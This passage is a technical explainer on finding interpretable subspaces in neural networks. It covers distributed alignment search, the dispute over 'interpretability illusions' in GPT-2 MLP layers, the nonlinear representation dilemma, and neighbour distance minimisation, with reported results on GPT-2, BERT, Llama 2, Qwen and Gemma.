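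These changes to queries and keys do not affect the residual stream, where most of the SAEs in the previous sections were trained. Transformers usually normalise the residual vector by its length before each layer. This normalisation commutes with rotations but not with most other linear maps, so cosines between residual vectors are better defined than cosines between queries. They may still measure similarity in meaning poorly if a few directions account for most of the variance.

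## Rotations found and tested by changing a model's activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction in its activations by changing an activation along that direction, letting the network finish its computation, and checking whether the output changes as expected. This is more direct than measuring the angles between directions, which doesn't show whether the network uses them. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation so that such changes have the expected effect on the output. Neighbour distance minimisation finds a rotation from the activations alone, and researchers then use the test to check the result.

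### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but copies part of its internal state from a run on another input, the source. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden neurons rotate them by 20°:

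h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) achieves this, with a sum of 1.88.

Suppose we think that the first neuron stores p and the second stores q. We can test this in three steps:

1. Run the network on the source (1, 1) and record h₁, which is 0.60.
2. Run it on the base (0, 1), where the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and replace the −0.34 with 0.60.
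3. Compare the result with the algorithm. Changing p to true in "false and true" should make the answer true, but the network's sum is only 1.54, so it still answers "false".

The hypothesis is therefore wrong. Swapping the second neuron instead gives a sum of 0.94, so that neuron doesn't store p either. But if we rotate the two neurons back by 20°, the new coordinates equal x₁ and x₂. Copying the first of these from the source turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and after we undo the rotation, the network outputs "true". So the network stores p and q separately, along rotated directions rather than in individual neurons.

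In general, let Q be an orthogonal matrix and let P keep the coordinates we want to copy. The new activation is

h_base + QᵀPQ(h_source − h_base).

For a single unit vector v, the change is v multiplied by the difference between v's dot products with the two activations. The component perpendicular to v stays the same.

### Training the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find Q, given a trained network, which it leaves unchanged, and an algorithm that researchers think the network may implement. For many pairs of base and source inputs, DAS computes what the algorithm would output for the base if one of its variables took its value from the source. It then adjusts Q so that copying the matching coordinates from source to base makes the network give the same output. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

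Researchers must choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a later version that also learns the number of coordinates, by training the boundaries between blocks of coordinates along with the rotation.

DAS finds a subspace for each variable but no particular axes within it. Rotating the copied coordinates among themselves leaves QᵀPQ unchanged, so every such rotation gives the same test result.

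### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first trained small networks to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results.

In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate results with an interchange accuracy of 100%, where chance is about 50%. A search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned subspaces reached 73%. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. A second rotation inside the subspace for the first comparison failed to find the first object's identity, scoring 51%. The network therefore seems to store whether the objects match, but not what they are.

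The second test used the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contained a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, DAS found subspaces for the negation and for the relation between the two words, again with 100% accuracy. This time, a second rotation could split the word-relation subspace into parts for the individual words, with 98% accuracy. The subspace contains the two words, and later layers can work out the relation from them. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a subspace stores the hypothesised variable itself, because swapping both words also swaps their relation.

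Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to random, untrained networks. It did no better than chance in small networks, but it beat chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. They conclude that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The results for large networks suggest the weaker conclusion that DAS needs a lot of random structure to do so.

### Separating the attributes of a city

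The attributes of real objects are a harder test, because a model may store many of them in the same activations. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark from 3,552 cities, along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a proposed subspace for continents, they take a prompt about which continent Paris is in and replace the activations in that subspace with those from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same swap in a prompt about the language spoken in Paris should leave the answer as French.

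The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes correctly and how often the others stay the same. Copying nothing would score about 0.5, because the other attributes would all stay the same. Copying everything would also score about 0.5, so that score is not evidence of separation.

Huang and colleagues compared methods including PCA, sparse autoencoders, linear classifiers and selections of single neurons on Llama 2 7B. A version of DAS that trains a subspace to change one attribute while leaving the others alone performed best. This ranking is not surprising, because the benchmark measures almost exactly what DAS was trained to do, while PCA and the sparse autoencoder learned their directions without attribute labels. The autoencoder also introduced reconstruction errors. The more useful finding is that the DAS subspaces worked for cities or prompts absent from their training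 data, so overfitting cannot explain their success.

### A subspace that works for the wrong reason

DAS gives a high score to any subspace that changes the output correctly, even one the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

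The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third neuron. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the source's value along this direction into the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output because the swap used the variation in the first neuron to switch on the second, which is normally inactive. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores x along this direction.

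Activations in a transformer's MLP layers can vary along many directions without affecting the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to encode the position.

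The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name. The second row keeps only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, the main name-copying heads.

| What the researchers copied | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
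|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can have an effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects, as we would expect if the direction carries the position. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and the effect disappears if we copy the whole layer. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, even though that direction could not reflect anything the MLP had learned.

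They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Copying one direction in an MLP layer could change the model's answer about where a landmark is, although copying the whole layer had a negligible effect. They also showed that some methods for editing facts in a model's weights are nearly equivalent to copying a direction in this way. This helps explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact.

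### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information and are not illusions.

Their first objection is that the test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the signal. But part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the third neuron as misleading.

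This calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than unit length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled it. Rescaling removes the drop and returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the drop larger. The misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output and rescaling turns both vectors into that direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two cases in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 dimensions.

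Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference disappears but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that models often spread a signal over several components, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

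The third objection is that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only encode "give the other answer". This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found nearly the same numbers: an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced most of the position signal to the attention heads of layer 8, though no single head was enough. The two groups therefore agree about where GPT-2 stores the position but disagree about whether the MLP direction is informative. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP may contain two signals that normally cancel and that the swap separates. They find this implausible because, by their argument,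 such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network, and the result with random weights supports them.

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by working in the residual stream, where information cannot bypass the intervention. They can also easily check for it by copying the whole layer.

### Why restrict the map to a rotation?

DAS uses a rotation, but an interchange intervention can use any invertible map, including a nonlinear one. We could apply the map to the activations, swap some of the new coordinates and apply the inverse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without restrictions on the map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm perfectly.

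The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has an activation that produces it. Because an activation then identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm and put it in its own coordinate, even if the network never computes that variable. After a swap, the inverse map can send the result to an activation that produces the required output.

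Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen in practice. Using nonlinear maps, they repeated the equality experiment and reached over 80% accuracy on random networks. On the task with two names, they reached 100% on randomly initialised language models and near-perfect accuracy on small trained models that cannot do the task. Simpler maps were enough for models that had trained longer, so the complexity of the map may itself be informative. But there is no agreed way to decide how much complexity is too much.

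This argument supports linear maps in general more than rotations in particular. Under a general linear map, each coordinate has a reading direction r and a writing direction w, which need only satisfy r·w = 1. A swap changes the activation by w multiplied by r·(h_source − h_base). In the copying network, such a map can read from the first neuron and write to the second with any strength. A rotation must use the same unit vector for reading and writing. If that vector has entries a and b for the two neurons, the strength is ab, which cannot exceed 1/2. Orthogonality therefore limits the strength of misleading swaps but does not prevent them.

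The restriction also limits which factors DAS can separate. In the running linear example, the first factor's writing direction is (2, 1), but its reading direction is (2, −1)/3, so no single direction can both read the first factor correctly and change it without affecting the second. DAS can separate two factors only if their writing directions are perpendicular or the network's later layers ignore the error.

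The theorem also doesn't imply that networks store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored nonlinearly. The dilemma in their title is that a rotation would miss this information, but a map flexible enough to find it could also find structure that isn't there.

### Groups of mutually exclusive features

DAS can test only the variables that somebody thinks of. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces without a hypothesis about the algorithm. They assume that features come in groups, that features from different groups are independent, and that at most one feature in a group is active at a time. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "a".

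A network can give overlapping directions to a group of features that never occur together, because they cannot interfere. Features from different groups often do occur together, so they are better kept perpendicular. Each group should therefore have its own subspace, with superposition within subspaces but not between them. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion is a more fundamental cause of superposition than sparsity, which was Elhage and colleagues' explanation.

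They tested this with the same kind of toy network, which compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group had one randomly chosen feature active 75% of the time and none active the rest of the time. The trained network explained about 94% of the variance. Features from different groups had perpendicular directions, while those in the same group overlapped.

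The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from different groups then rarely occurred together. This could matter for language models, where many kinds of information are relevant only occasionally.

### Minimising the distance between neighbours

To find these subspaces, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) rotates every activation by an orthogonal matrix Q and divides the coordinates into blocks. For each activation and each block, it finds the closest other activation, using only that block's coordinates to measure distance. It then adjusts Q to minimise the average distance to these neighbours, summed over the blocks.

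Suppose one group has three features whose directions lie in a plane, and another has two features on a line perpendicular to that plane. If one block is the plane and the other is the line, the activations in the plane lie along three rays, so each has close neighbours. If the first block instead combines the line with one direction from the plane, it mixes the two groups, so its activations spread over an area and the distances between neighbours grow.

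For example, four activations might lie at (±1, ±1). If each block is one of the original coordinates, every activation has a neighbour with the same value in each block, so all the distances are zero. After a 45° rotation, the first coordinate takes the values 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two middle activations still have a neighbour at distance zero, but the outer two are 1.41 from their nearest neighbours. The average distance is 0.71 for each block, so NDM would select the original coordinates.

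### Total correlation

Huang and Hahn also justify the objective in terms of information. The total correlation between blocks b₁, b₂, … is

H(b₁) + H(b₂) + … − H(h),

where H is the entropy. If every block had one coordinate, this would be the mutual information that ICA minimises. As in ICA, a rotation leaves the last term unchanged, so only the block entropies matter. Points that lie closer to their neighbours have lower entropy, and a standard estimator calculates entropy from the logarithms of these distances.

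NDM uses blocks instead of single coordinates because the features in a group are not independent. For example, if three features lie 120° apart in a plane and only one is active at a time, no two axes in the plane are independent, so ICA cannot correctly split the plane into independent components. NDM can keep the plane together as one independent subspace. Like DAS, it does not determine the axes within a block, because rotating the block leaves the distances between its activations unchanged.

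Unlike ICA, NDM does not whiten the activations first, so it assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular in the original space. It also has no guarantee like Comon's theorem.

The link to total correlation is only approximate, as Huang and Hahn acknowledge. NDM minimises the distances rather than their logarithms, because taking logarithms did not help in practice. The standard estimator also multiplies the logarithms by the number of dimensions, so it would give more weight to large blocks than NDM does.

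### Choosing the size of the subspaces

NDM also determines the number and sizes of the blocks during training. It starts with small blocks of equal size, 32 dimensions each for GPT-2 Small, and trains Q for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the pair's combined number of dimensions. If the result is above a threshold, the two blocks are still dependent, so NDM merges them. It continues training and merging until no pair is above the threshold.

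The threshold is necessary because merging everything into one block would leave no dependence between blocks. Its value also affects the number of subspaces. With the most thorough neighbour search and the longer training schedule, the lowest threshold produced nine subspaces in each GPT-2 layer and the highest produced 12 to 15.

On the toy network with 40 features, NDM found two subspaces of six dimensions, each almost entirely devoted to one group. It also recovered four groups in 12 dimensions. With 400 features in four groups, compressed into 64 dimensions, it found five subspaces instead of four. The merging worked well, but the rotation sometimes got stuck before fully separating the groups. To reduce this problem in the toy networks, Huang and Hahn had to restart parts of the rotation at random.

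### Five tests on GPT-2

Nobody knows the true feature groups of a language model, so Huang and Hahn used circuits that others had already identified in GPT-2 Small. Four tests involve the task with two names. The fifth uses sentences about an event that began in a year such as 1732, for which the model must predict a later end year. For each test, they copied the activations in one subspace at a time from a changed input and measured the effect on the model's answer. If a subspace corresponds to a variable in the circuit, nearly all of the effect should come from that subspace.

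They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. A very large subspace could raise the coefficient by containing most of the information, so they also calculated it after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

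The strongest alternative grouped an SAE's atoms into clusters and built a subspace from each. The table compares the two methods on the plain coefficient, then on the average of all three versions.

| Information | NDM, plain | SAE clusters, plain | NDM, average | SAE clusters, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
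| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| The repeated name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Across the five tests, NDM averaged 0.71 and the SAE clusters averaged 0.56. The better of two ways to assign principal components to subspaces scored 0.38, and a random rotation scored 0.21, the same as the original coordinates. In the test on starting years, copying one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and copying the next most important subspace lowered it by five.

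NDM's advantage is not consistent. In layer 8, the SAE clusters scored higher than NDM on the plain coefficient in both tests. For the position of the repeated name, they also scored higher after dividing by variance, with 0.54 against NDM's 0.38, and the principal components beat NDM on that measure too.

The 0.71 is also the best score from 24 combinations of settings, which Huang and Hahn compared on these same five tests. The lowest score was 0.52 and the median was 0.63, but 22 of the 24 combinations beat the best SAE clusters, which they had also chosen from several settings. Picking the best combination therefore exaggerates NDM's lead but doesn't explain it. When Huang and Hahn trained on a different general collection of text, the best combination's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

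These subspaces are less likely than those from DAS to work for the wrong reason, because NDM's training doesn't use the model's outputs. It therefore doesn't reward combining one direction that varies and another that could affect the answer. Huang and Hahn also worked in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took an activation and looked for other texts whose activations were similar within that subspace. In layer 4 of GPT-2, one subspace grouped texts by the current word, another by the previous word, a third by the position in the text and a fourth by topic. Each subspace's meaning usually stayed the same across inputs, like that of a variable in a program.

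The division was sometimes less clear. Five of the 11 subspaces in layer 4 contained slightly different information about the last few words. Another recorded whether an unusual word had appeared before, but otherwise seemed to store the current word. Huang and Hahn could not explain two subspaces in layer 4 and four of the 13 in layer 9.

They also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, on texts that contradict facts learned in training. The text claims that the physicist Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must later complete a sentence about which prize Planck won. It can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from training. To disrupt recall, the researchers copied subspace activations from a version of the text with an invented name in both places. To disrupt copying, they replaced only the first mention of the name, so that the claim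 no longer concerned Planck.

Without any intervention, Qwen gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Disrupting recall in one 256-dimensional subspace raised this to 100%, while disrupting copying in the same subspace had no effect. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had subspaces that affected only one of the two processes. With random rotations or principal components, subspaces that affected one process tended to affect the other too.

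This is good evidence that NDM separates the two processes better than the alternatives do, but weaker evidence about what the subspaces contain, because nobody has worked out the full circuits in these models. A subspace might hold a signal that triggers recall, such as the person's name, instead of the recalled fact.

### A hypothesis or a structural assumption

DAS and NDM both learn an orthogonal matrix and divide the rotated space into blocks, but they need different kinds of information. DAS needs a hypothesis about the network's algorithm and pairs of inputs that show what each variable should do. It can then find a variable that occupies a single dimension, even if it is correlated with others. Its main risk is that training produces the expected outputs through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

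NDM needs no labels, but it assumes that the model keeps unrelated information in perpendicular subspaces. It may merge variables that are strongly related, such as a city's country and continent, so Huang and Hahn chose not to test it on separating the attributes in RAVEL. DAS may still separate such variables, because its training can reward changing one without the other.

NDM can also fail to isolate variables that need only one or two dimensions, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its blocks for GPT-2 start with 32 dimensions and can only grow, so such a variable will share a block with other information. Smaller starting blocks might help, but Huang and Hahn have not tested them thoroughly on language models. Dividing one layer already takes about two hours on an H100 processor for GPT-2 Small and eight hours for the larger models.
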